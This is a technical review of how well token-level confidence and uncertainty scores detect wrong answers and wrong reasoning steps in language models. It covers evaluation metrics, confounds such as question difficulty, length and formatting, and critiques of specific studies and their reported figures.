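AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct item. Pairing each of the two wrong answers, A and C, with each of the four right ones gives eight pairs. A scores higher than all four right answers, and C scores higher than D, E and F but lower than B. The verifier therefore orders seven of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of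 errors caught against the share of correct items wrongly flagged at every threshold, and the area under it equals the value found by counting pairs.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, the highest one that catches at least 95% of errors. With only two errors, the verifier has to catch both, which means flagging everything from 0.6 upwards. That includes B, one of the four right answers, so FPR@95 is 25%. A few errors with very low suspicion scores can raise FPR@95 sharply while hardly changing AUROC.

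The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) uses precision, the share of flagged items that are errors. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each error. Precision is 1/1 at A and 2/3 at C, so the AUPR is 0.83. A random score would get roughly the error rate, here 0.33. Thoria and colleagues prefer AUPR because their models' failure rates ranged from 5% to 84%, and AUROC can look good even when most flags are false alarms. An AUPR should be compared with the error rate, though. The white-box method of Zhao and colleagues had an AUPR of only 0.29 on arithmetic steps, but 1.2% of the steps were wrong, so this was about 24 times the chance level.

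### Ranking and calibration can come apart

All three measures depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing the six estimates by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.875, but the verifier now puts the average chance of error at 5% when a third of the answers are wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this kind of mismatch. It sorts the items into bins by their estimated probability and compares each bin's average estimate with the observed frequency:

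$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $|B_b|$ is the number of items in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of items, $\bar{p}_b$ is the bin's average estimate and $\bar{y}_b$ is its share of errors. The six reduced estimates all fall in the lowest of ten equal-width bins, so the ECE is 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28.

Conversely, if a third of the answers are wrong and a verifier gives every answer a one-third chance of error, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied.

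Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this contrast in small Qwen2.5 models. The confidence the models stated in words, converted to probabilities, had an ECE of 0.037 on 842 questions. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE of 0.070 but twice the resolution, which measures how much accuracy varies between bins. The stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%.

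The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, reflects both properties. Agreement scored better, at 0.147 against 0.171 (lower is better). ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15. When Ghosh and colleagues reduced the bins from 15 to 10, the ECE of a probe on the model's activations fell from 0.050 to 0.034.

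Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than bad ranking. Given some labelled examples, one can correct the scale of the scores without changing their order, but this doesn't improve the ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures only ranking, because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples is coarse. Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on the number itself, for example by accepting every answer with an estimated chance of error below 5%.

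### Comparing answers to the same question

An AUROC also depends on which items are paired. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a confidence of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives an AUROC of 0.9, but within each question every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score differs between the two questions but not between right and wrong answers to the same question.

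Problem difficulty is thus the first confound to rule out, by comparing only answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues did this for five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, with about 660,000 responses in all. Their score was the average gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token. Its AUROC was 0.80 when all answers were pooled, but 0.58 for pairs of answers to the same question. The weaker same-question result had little effect on the pooled AUROC because 99% of the pooled pairs were answers to different questions.

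A well-calibrated score can still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of getting confidence from a model. A yes-or-no statement of confidence had the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but when a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, it ranked the right one higher only 52% of the time. P(True) had a higher calibration error, 0.030, but ranked the right answer higher 62% of the time. It was also the most useful of the four for weighting votes between answers.

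The pooled figure is useful for some purposes. A customer with a single answer benefits from knowing that the question is hard for the model. Someone choosing the best of 64 answers to one question does not, so only the same-question figure is relevant to that choice. That figure is limited because it excludes questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this removed a third of the model-question combinations.

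Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so they are not independent observations. Yeadon and colleagues therefore computed their error margins by resampling whole questions, each with all of its traces. Resampling individual traces would have made the margins too narrow.

### Twelve scores under one protocol

*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (Chi, 2026), a workshop paper, applied the same-question comparison to twelve simple scores. Two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each attempted 400 mathematics problems 64 times at a temperature of 0.6. A program marked each attempt by its final answer, so the study did not measure errors in individual steps. A problem counted only if the model solved it at least twice and failed at least twice. This left 62 of the 140 hard problems for Qwen and 64 for Llama. Most of the excluded problems were ones the models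 hardly ever solved.

Some of the twelve scores are single numbers, such as the entropy at the last token, the mean entropy or the length of the solution. Others summarise the whole sequence of entropies. For these, Chi measured how close a solution's sequence was to the average for right solutions to the same problem and to the average for wrong ones, leaving the solution under test out of the averages (leave-one-out).

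An example in the paper shows the difficulty with entropy. The problem is to find the expected number of primes in 720 rolls of a fair die. One solution gives the correct answer, 360, with a final-token entropy of 0.012. Another contains the false equation 720 × 3/6 = 1080 and has an even lower entropy of 0.008. A third gives 480, with an entropy of 0.341. Treating high entropy as a sign of error flags the third solution but misses the second, for an AUROC of 0.5.

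Chi argues that high entropy goes with errors on some problems and with right answers on others, so the main results use whichever direction gives the higher AUROC on each problem. An AUROC of 0.3, for example, becomes 0.7. A working verifier could not do this, because choosing the direction requires the labels. This method also raises the AUROC of useless scores, since a chance result of 0.42 becomes 0.58. To measure this effect, Chi shuffled the labels 1,000 times per problem. The shuffled data gave an AUROC of about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama, so the main results should be compared with these chance levels instead of 0.5.

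The table gives median AUROCs on hard problems for five of the scores. The fixed direction is a single direction that Chi learned from other problems.

| Score | Better direction per problem (Qwen / Llama) | One fixed direction (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-token entropy | 0.720 / 0.747 | 0.470 / 0.481 |
| First-token entropy | 0.726 / 0.671 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| Mean entropy | 0.655 / 0.654 | 0.533 / 0.479 |
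| Shape of the entropy curve | 0.602 / 0.673 | 0.595 / 0.597 |
| Distribution of the entropies | 0.650 / 0.605 | 0.577 / 0.576 |
| Chance level | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

With the better direction, all twelve scores fell between 0.60 and 0.75, so the weakest were no better than chance. The study had too few problems to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.12, so the order of the scores means little. With one fixed direction, final-token entropy dropped to 0.47 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The two scores that use the whole sequence of entropies kept most of their modest performance.

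The figures for first-token entropy suggest a problem with the method. All 64 solutions to a problem start from the same prompt, so the model computes the same distribution for the first token, and its entropy can't separate right solutions from wrong ones. The fixed-direction result of exactly 0.500 fits this. The 0.73 and 0.67 in the other column must come from the method.

Leave-one-out is a likely cause. Removing a right solution moves the average of the remaining right solutions slightly away from it, so every solution looks a little less like its own group. This pushes the AUROC of an uninformative score below 0.5, and choosing the better direction then flips it above 0.5, so the score appears to detect errors. If the single-number scores went through the same procedure, the 0.72 and 0.75 for final-token entropy are suspect too. Without leave-one-out, the same score got 0.588 and 0.579,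 about chance level. The fixed-direction column is therefore safer to rely on.

The study also doesn't establish how much pooling matters. Chi warns that pooled evaluation lets a score benefit from differences in difficulty between problems, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' data. But in Chi's own results the pooled AUROCs are lower than the within-problem ones, at 0.536 and 0.571 for final-token entropy. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because choosing a direction for each problem raised the within-problem AUROCs. Compared with the fixed-direction figures, the pooled AUROCs are higher for final-token entropy and mixed for the shape of the curve.

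Chi also tested P(True) on Qwen's hard problems. Without examples in the prompt, it reached 0.911, far above the twelve simple scores, but it worked better reversed on 97.3% of problems. That rate indicates a consistently reversed score, perhaps because of a sign error in the code. If so, reversing it once for all problems would keep nearly all of its accuracy. Chi calls the orientation unstable, but an unstable score would flip on about half of the problems. With examples in the prompt, P(True) scored 0.865 and flipped less consistently, on 27.9% of problems. Neither 0.911 nor 0.865 shows how P(True) would perform with a fixed direction, which Chi does not report.

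### Length, position and formatting

Even right and wrong answers to the same question can differ in ways that affect a score without reflecting the quality of the reasoning, most obviously in length. Across four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 for length alone in eight models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Anyone proposing a score based on token probabilities should also report the AUROC of length alone as a baseline, since counting tokens requires no probabilities.

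A further check is to remove the part of the score that length predicts and recompute the AUROC. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B, which fell to 0.474 after this correction. Another option is to compare only traces of similar length. Thoria and colleagues removed the text after the final answer, which is a weaker control because it leaves in any detours before the answer. Such corrections can also remove real evidence of errors if a model writes more because it is stuck. A score that fails these checks may still detect errors, but it adds little beyond length.

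Testing whether length itself changes a score requires an experiment. *U-Space* kept the question and answer fixed and filled the reasoning with longer and longer counting sequences (1, 2, 3 and so on). This filler contains no information about the answer, so a good score should hardly change. Instead, averaged scores drifted towards a similar floor.

Step-level tests also have to control for a step's position in the trace. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors occur in the first few steps. If a model's confidence tends to rise along a trace, low confidence will coincide with errors even if errors don't affect it. Position is also a problem in the data from Zhao and colleagues, who discarded everything after the first wrong step, so every wrong step is the last one in its trace. The remedy is to compare wrong steps with right steps at the same position, preferably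 from other solutions to the same question, and to report how well step number alone predicts errors.

Formatting affects both the scores and the labels. Zhou and colleagues found an average logit gap of 23.1 for tokens containing digits, 18.5 for punctuation and layout, and 14.6 for ordinary words. A solution written mostly in equations will therefore look more confident than one that explains the same steps in prose. To test this, they averaged the score within each token type and weighted the types equally. This improved the ranking for most of the models, so the mix of tokens had been adding noise. Chi recomputed entropy using only the text before the boxed final answer, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.02.

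Formatting can also cause the program that marks the answers to reject correct ones. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic marks and found five mistakes. In all five, the program had rejected a correct mathematics answer because of how the model wrote it. If an unusual format also lowers the model's token probabilities, the test will count low scores on these correct answers as detected errors.

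*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that mistakes in marking answers bias the AUROC if they correlate with the confidence score. Mistakes unrelated to the score only add noise and at worst pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The paper compares eight confidence methods under seven ways of marking answers, and the ranking of the methods changed with the marking. Using answer length alone as the score did well when the marking measured word overlap with a reference answer, but came last when another language model judged correctness. To check for this bias, an evaluator can mark the answers again by a second method and have people check a sample, particularly the low-confidence answers that the first method marked wrong.

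## How well confidence scores detect wrong answers and wrong steps

Confidence scores detect wrong answers moderately well but wrong steps poorly. The best results come from experiments where a model answers the same question many times and a program uses the scores to choose among the answers.

### Choosing among sampled answers

Kang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write up to 64 answers per question and kept the one with the highest self-certainty, which measures how far the model's distributions are from uniform. They compared this with taking the first answer that a program could read. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, choosing the most self-certain of 64 answers raised accuracy from 49.1% to 56.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.9%.

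A majority vote over the same 64 answers, which uses no probabilities, did better still, at 63.4% on MATH and 91.0% on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the answer's confidence rank added little. The best of the four weightings beat plain voting by 0.4 points on average, and the heaviest lowered accuracy on MATH to 60.0%. Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose traces had the highest average self-certainty. With this rule, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64. A wrong answer from a single very confident trace can beat a right answer that appears thirty times, and drawing more samples makes such a trace more likely.

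Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as programming, where voting is impossible because two correct programs rarely match word for word. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, picking the program with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This held for both models tested, and accuracy improved with more samples.

Fu and colleagues report larger gains from DeepConf, which can discard low-confidence traces before the vote. The table shows some of their accuracy results, in per cent, on two 2025 mathematics competitions with 512 traces per question. The vote in the last column counts only the answers from the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over their final 2,048 tokens.

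| Model and competition | One trace | Majority vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Most confident 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

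Weighting by mean confidence hardly changes the vote, so the gains come from the filter. Across the study's 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the filter in the last column raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average but lowered it in three cases. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident but wrong traces. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem. Fu and colleagues repeated every measurement 64 times but drew the traces from the same pool for the same problems, so the repeats don't show how well the method would work on other problems.

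DeepConf also saves computation by abandoning a trace when its confidence drops too low. The strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 complete traces, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. The lenient version used 19% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +1.6 points. Some of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the vote weight. Plain voting could use a similar rule, so the token savings overstate how much the confidence scores contribute.

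DeepConf's scores did less well in an independent test. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* applied them to 128 traces per question from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 300 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Keeping the most confident 90% of traces changed the result by at most one question in 300. Keeping only 10% lowered accuracy on all three sets, with MMLU falling from 81.7% to about 74%. The paper attributes this to having fewer traces, since 10% of 128 leaves about 13 votes and 10% of 512 leaves 51. That is plausible, but it makes the strict filter risky for anyone who can't generate hundreds of traces. A small neural network trained on the confidence sequences did best, beating plain voting by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

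*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about rewriting parts of a trace, used the mean log-likelihood to pick the best of ten answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, this gave 73.0% accuracy on MATH500, a subset of MATH. A single answer was right 48.1% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 66.8% at 0.25, so lowering the temperature alone gave most of the improvement. Compared with a single answer at the lower temperature, picking the best of ten raised accuracy in 11 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, made no difference in two and lowered it in two. Both losses were outside mathematics, on graduate-level science questions and a test of logical fallacies.

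### Predicting whether an answer is wrong

Someone with only one answer can't take a majority vote and has to rely on the answer's confidence score. Ding and colleagues tested how well entropy distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, using 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 questions in MATH500. Mean entropy was 0.371 nats per token for wrong answers and 0.177 for right ones. Entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.760).

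That figure pools answers to different questions, so it partly reflects how difficult the questions were. Ding and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The model gave both right and wrong answers to 463 questions, and for 88% of these the wrong answers had higher mean entropy. This is better evidence that entropy reflects more than difficulty. But they compared averages of several answers, which differ more reliably than two individual answers do.

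Entropy was also lower for wrong answers to questions the model usually got wrong than for wrong answers to questions it usually got right. Entropy is therefore better at detecting an occasional slip than a mistake the model makes nearly every time. Ding and colleagues inspected the errors that remained after using entropy to rewrite parts of the traces. In about a third of these errors, or 7.6% of all problems, the model was confidently wrong and entropy had no noticeable peak.

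In the same data, averaging entropy over a trace worked better than taking the highest entropy at any single token, with AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.677 respectively. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, found a small advantage for measuring entropy over short windows. On answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to four sets of questions, this method had an average AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.734 for mean entropy and 0.735 for the single highest entropy. A short window is less sensitive to one odd word than a single token is, but it still shows a local drop in confidence.

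Xu and colleagues compared 19 existing scores and found that performance depended more on the type of question than on which of the better scores was used. Mean entropy reached an AUROC of 0.816 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, but no score exceeded 0.661 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Performance also varied by type of error. Their trained classifier, TRACE+, had an AUROC of 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names and similar short spans, and 0.607 for false factual claims. A model that has learned a misconception from its training data can repeat it with high confidence.

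Averaged over the four sets, TRACE+ reached 0.792, against 0.758 for the best existing score, the total log-probability of the answer. On seven other models, it reached between 0.790 and 0.844. Without answer length as an input, the average fell to 0.757. Xu and colleagues also trained the classifier on three sets and tested it on the fourth. When the fourth set was multilingual questions, the AUROC was still 0.814, but the Brier score was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a 50% chance of being right. The scores can therefore still rank answers usefully on a new kind of question when they are inaccurate as probabilities.

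Grünefeld and colleagues obtained the highest AUROCs for longer reasoning. They took one trace per question from each of five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained a classifier on 30 numbers describing how uncertainty changes along the trace. On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807. Self-certainty's AUROC on the same traces ranged from 0.491 to 0.728 and matched the classifier's for only one model, Qwen 3. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled traces from the same benchmark, while self-certainty involves no training.

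A classifier using only the five numbers that describe next-token entropy, which a black-box verifier can compute, had an AUROC between 0.684 and 0.788 on GSM8K. Results were less consistent on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, where the full classifier reached 0.799 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.550 and 0.519 for two of the smaller models, which is close to guessing.

Grünefeld and colleagues still reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. Solutions to these grade-school problems can be about that short, especially from a model that doesn't write long reasoning, so 300 tokens may cover most of a trace. *Confidence Geometry* found that windows near the end of a trace were generally the most informative. The two results are compatible. The opening of a trace may show that a question is hard for the model, which is enough to predict many errors when each question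 has only one trace. Signs that a particular attempt is failing may appear only later.

### Scoring single steps

Zhao and colleagues tested five simple scores on the individual steps of traces from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used GSM8K problems and computer-generated arithmetic and Boolean expressions with 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators. The arithmetic expressions combine single-digit numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the Boolean ones combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not". The final data contain 155,434 arithmetic steps (1.2% wrong), 126,624 Boolean steps (0.2% wrong) and 8,737 GSM8K steps (6.6% wrong).

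The labelling affects those shares. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 arithmetic expressions at each of the four lengths, and the model's accuracy implies about 9,250 wrong final answers. Each trace with a wrong answer should contain a first wrong step, but only about 1,900 steps are labelled "wrong". Zhao and colleagues required a program and a larger model to agree on every label, which presumably removed most of the others. They acknowledge that this rule was more likely to remove ambiguous errors, so the remaining errors may be unusually clear.

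The GSM8K labels raise the opposite concern. A program couldn't check these steps, so the labels come from the larger model alone. It marked a first wrong step in about 577 traces. If each of the 1,319 test questions contributed one trace, only about 320 traces had a wrong answer, so the model also marked errors in more than 250 traces with a right answer, about a quarter of all such traces. In *ProcessBench*, human experts found errors in only 3.5% of the grade-school solutions with right answers, though other models wrote those solutions. Many of the GSM8K error labels are therefore probably the larger model's mistakes, and random mistakes of this kind would pull every score's AUROC towards 0.5.

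The table gives the AUROC of each score, followed by its FPR@95, for which lower is better.

| Score | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.588 / 95% | 0.619 / 85% | 0.549 / 92% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 / 91% | 0.602 / 86% | 0.555 / 91% |
| Entropy | 0.536 / 98% | 0.600 / 85% | 0.567 / 87% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.588 / 91% | 0.597 / 87% | 0.544 / 92% |
| Energy | 0.511 / 95% | 0.765 / 74% | 0.626 / 86% |

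Energy is clearly the best score on arithmetic and GSM8K. A verifier that has only probabilities, without raw logits, reaches an AUROC of at most 0.619 on arithmetic and 0.567 on GSM8K. On the Boolean steps, energy is close to chance. The differences in the Boolean column mean little, because the test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 50 wrong Boolean steps, which puts the standard error of an AUROC at around 0.04.

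All five scores use only the logits at the final token of a step, so they can miss an error made earlier in the step. In the second step of the running example, the model multiplies 7 by 14 when it should add them, and it chooses multiplication in the first words of the step. By the end of "7 \* 14 = 98", the product is easy to predict, so confidence at the final token may be no lower than in a correct step. Averaging over the whole step would include the point where the model chose the wrong operation, but it would also include many routine tokens.

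### What the false alarms look like in practice

An AUROC of 0.765 may sound useful, but a reviewer needs to know how many of the flagged steps are wrong. This share, the precision, depends on how common errors are. If $\pi$ is the share of steps that are wrong and the threshold catches 95% of them, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR@95}}$$

If 1.2% of 10,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, there are 120 wrong steps. At this threshold, energy flags 114 of them, but it also flags 73.86% of the 9,880 correct steps, or about 7,300. About 1.5% of the roughly 7,400 flagged steps are therefore wrong, compared with 1.2% of steps picked at random.

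The flags provide some information, mostly about which steps are correct. Of the roughly 2,600 unflagged steps, only six (0.2%) are wrong. But a reviewer would still have to read the flagged steps, which make up three quarters of the total. The flags also wouldn't help much in choosing which traces to read, because a correct four-step solution would have only about a one in 200 chance of having no flagged steps, assuming the flags are independent.

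The 1.2% share of wrong steps is probably too low for the model's real output, because the labelling removed many errors. If each of the 9,250 wrong answers had contributed one wrong step, the share would be closer to 6% and the precision about 7%, assuming that energy detected the missing errors equally well. On GSM8K, where 6.6% of the labelled steps are wrong, the precision is also about 7%. Both precisions are only slightly higher than the share of wrong steps.

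A verifier can use a higher threshold, but it will then miss more errors. The AUPR, which measures average precision over all thresholds, was 5.6% for energy on arithmetic, so about 17 in 18 flags are wrong on average. This precision is still nearly five times the chance level, so the steps that energy ranks as most suspicious are worth more attention than the rest.

### Why answers are easier to judge than steps

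One reason for the gap is the amount of text behind each score. Suppose the scores of right and wrong items follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their means differ by $d$ standard deviations. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging $n$ independent tokens multiplies $d$ by $\sqrt{n}$. A single token with an AUROC of 0.55 is almost useless, but the average of 25 such tokens would have an AUROC of about 0.74. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Still, a trace has hundreds of tokens, and the step scores of Zhao and colleagues use just one.

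A confidence score can also predict wrong answers by tracking how difficult the question is, without detecting any particular mistake. Steps in the same trace share that difficulty, so a score needs other information to tell wrong steps from correct ones. A score for the whole trace also covers the text after a mistake, which may contain hesitation or contradictions. Zhao and colleagues removed that text from their data.

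It is misleading to compare AUROCs for detecting wrong answers directly with AUROCs for detecting wrong steps, as Grünefeld and colleagues do. They present their AUROC of 0.783 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K as an improvement on the 0.702 that Zhao and colleagues reached with their white-box method. Both results use the same model and benchmark, but the 0.783 is for predicting whether a complete trace ends in a wrong answer, which about a quarter of traces do. The 0.702 is for recognising a wrong step from the computation at its last token, using labels from another model.

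The comparison also does not favour black-box methods over white-box ones, because the 0.783 relies partly on gradients. Grünefeld and colleagues got 0.717 with next-token entropy alone. A fair test would run both methods on the same labels, for example by computing the uncertainty features within each step or by combining the step scores into one score per trace.

### Uses that these accuracies support

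It is reasonable to rank sampled answers by confidence, particularly for programs and other outputs that can't be put to a vote. Where voting is possible, confidence should adjust the vote, not replace it. The gains will probably be modest, since Zhou and colleagues measured a same-question AUROC of 0.58.

Stopping low-confidence traces early is also sensible, because if the program stops one that would have been right, others can take its place. The main danger is that the remaining traces give the same wrong answer with high confidence. A lenient threshold reduces this risk.

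A third use is deciding which answers a person should check first. Suppose 24% of answers are wrong, the score has an AUROC of 0.80, and the normal model above holds. A reviewer who read the fifth of answers ranked most likely to be wrong would find about half of the errors, and 58% of the answers they read would be wrong. To find 95% of the errors, they would have to read about three quarters of all the answers. The normal model is a simplification, but it predicts an FPR@95 of 73% from energy's AUROC on arithmetic, close to the measured 74%.

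The same calculation is a reason not to use confidence to approve answers without a check. The last errors take the most checking to find because the model made them confidently. Approving answers by their estimated probability of error is also unsafe on a new kind of question. TRACE+, for example, had a poor Brier score on multilingual questions.

None of these scores identifies wrong steps accurately enough to trigger automatic corrections. A program that rewrote every arithmetic step the energy score flagged at the 95% threshold would rewrite 64 correct steps for each wrong one.

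## What the scores respond to besides correct reasoning

A wrong answer can get a high confidence score because the written reasoning is fluent, because the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, or because training has raised the model's confidence in all its answers. Researchers have tested each explanation, but the quality of the evidence is uneven.

### Fluent but invalid working

A token's probability depends on how well it continues the text before it, so a trace can score well just by resembling ordinary worked mathematics. Kim and Kim tested how much this matters. Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini each wrote ten answers to every question in five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and two sets of logic questions. For each question, a program kept the answer with the best self-certainty, mean log-likelihood or entropy.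 They then disrupted the links between steps, recomputed the scores and checked whether the program still chose right answers. If the scores measured whether each step follows from the previous ones, the program should have chosen right answers much less often.

One disruption was to hide all earlier steps from the scoring model. The mean log-likelihood then becomes

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \log p(s^k_l \mid x, s^k_{<l})$$

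where $x$ is the question, $s^k_l$ is the $l$-th token of step $k$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. In the running example, the scoring model would process step 3, 98 + 7 = 105, without having seen step 2. The 98 would be harder to predict, but the 105 would still be easy. In a harsher version, Kim and Kim hid the question too. They also shuffled the steps, and in another test they computed the scores with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model too small to follow much of the reasoning.

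The program's choices became only slightly worse. The table gives the average percent accuracy across the three models and five benchmarks, based on the detailed results in the paper's appendix.

| Score | Original trace | Steps shuffled | Scored by the 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 57.3 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Entropy | 57.0 | 55.5 | 55.9 |

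In the main tables, hiding the earlier steps lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and hiding the question as well lowered it by 2.1. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly capture local fluency and familiar patterns.

The paper's numbers are hard to rely on because its prose, main tables and appendix disagree. The loss from hiding earlier steps is 6.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini in the prose, but 0.2 in the corresponding table. Qwen3-8B solves 36% of the GSM8K problems in the main tables, but 96% in the appendix, which is much more plausible for this model. The appendix is probably right, but it doesn't include the results of hiding steps from the ordinary scores.

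Even if the numbers are correct, a small loss in accuracy means little unless selection was much more accurate than random choice to begin with. If a random answer is right 55% of the time and the highest-scoring one 57% of the time, making the score useless lowers accuracy by only two points. Kim and Kim give a random baseline in only one case, Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA-Diamond, where average accuracy was 23.9%. The main table lists selection accuracy before any disruption as 21.7%, which leaves no gain to lose, but the appendix lists it as about 29%. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B solves 96% of the problems, so all ten answers to most of them are probably right, and any method of choosing among those answers would pick a correct one.

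When Kim and Kim used self-certainty to select among Llama's answers on GSM8K, the selected answer was right 89.5% of the time with the reasoning steps in order and 85.5% of the time with the steps shuffled. Kang and colleagues found that a single answer from the same model was right 82.1% of the time, which gives a rough baseline. If that baseline also holds under Kim and Kim's settings, shuffling removed about half of the benefit of selection.

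Two further tests used only Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where any loss could only be small. In one, GPT-4o mini paraphrased each step separately, which changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or one question. In the other, scoring only the beginning of each trace worked about as well as scoring all of it, and Kim and Kim found the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens sufficient. But they give the average output length as 22,000 characters, perhaps 6,000 tokens, so a cutoff in that range would leave many traces whole. Elsewhere the paper gives the cutoff in characters, which would make the test much stricter.

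Kim and Kim's proposed remedy helps test their explanation. They subtract half of the score computed without context from the ordinary score, which should remove the contribution of fluency and leave that of the links between steps. They report a small improvement over self-certainty in the text, but their table shows lower accuracy on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% instead of 58.6%. Removing part of fluency's contribution should have improved accuracy if fluency were only a distraction.

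Fluency may be evidence of correctness, because a model that has lost its way often writes less predictable text. *PiCSAR* (2026) ranks answers by the joint log-likelihood of the reasoning and the final answer, and found that correct traces had higher confidence in both parts. Selecting answers by this score improved results by 11.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 9.8 points on the 2025 AIME. These gains make the score useful for choosing among samples, but they don't establish that it measures logical validity. Kim and Kim found that the score keeps much of its ranking ability even when the scoring model can't follow the argument, which matters more to anyone who wants to treat a high score as a check of the argument.

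### Mistakes that the model repeats

A model may settle on a wrong approach early and then carry it out without showing uncertainty. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure. They contrast it with persistent uncertainty, in which the model never settles on an approach and signs of trouble accumulate throughout the trace.

To distinguish the two patterns, they computed their token-level features on the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens of each trace, and on the whole trace. For each length, they trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers and measured its AUPR. Under committed failure, AUPR should peak at an early length, which they call the commitment point, and fall as the classifier receives more of the trace. Under persistent uncertainty, the whole trace should give the highest AUPR.

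Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, showed the committed pattern on LiveCodeBench, where AUPR fell from 0.43 for the first 256 tokens to 0.37 for the whole trace. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, AUPR rose from 0.76 for the first 128 tokens to 0.82 for the whole trace. Thoria and colleagues classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark as committed and nine as persistent, and reported that their predictions held in 20 of the 23.

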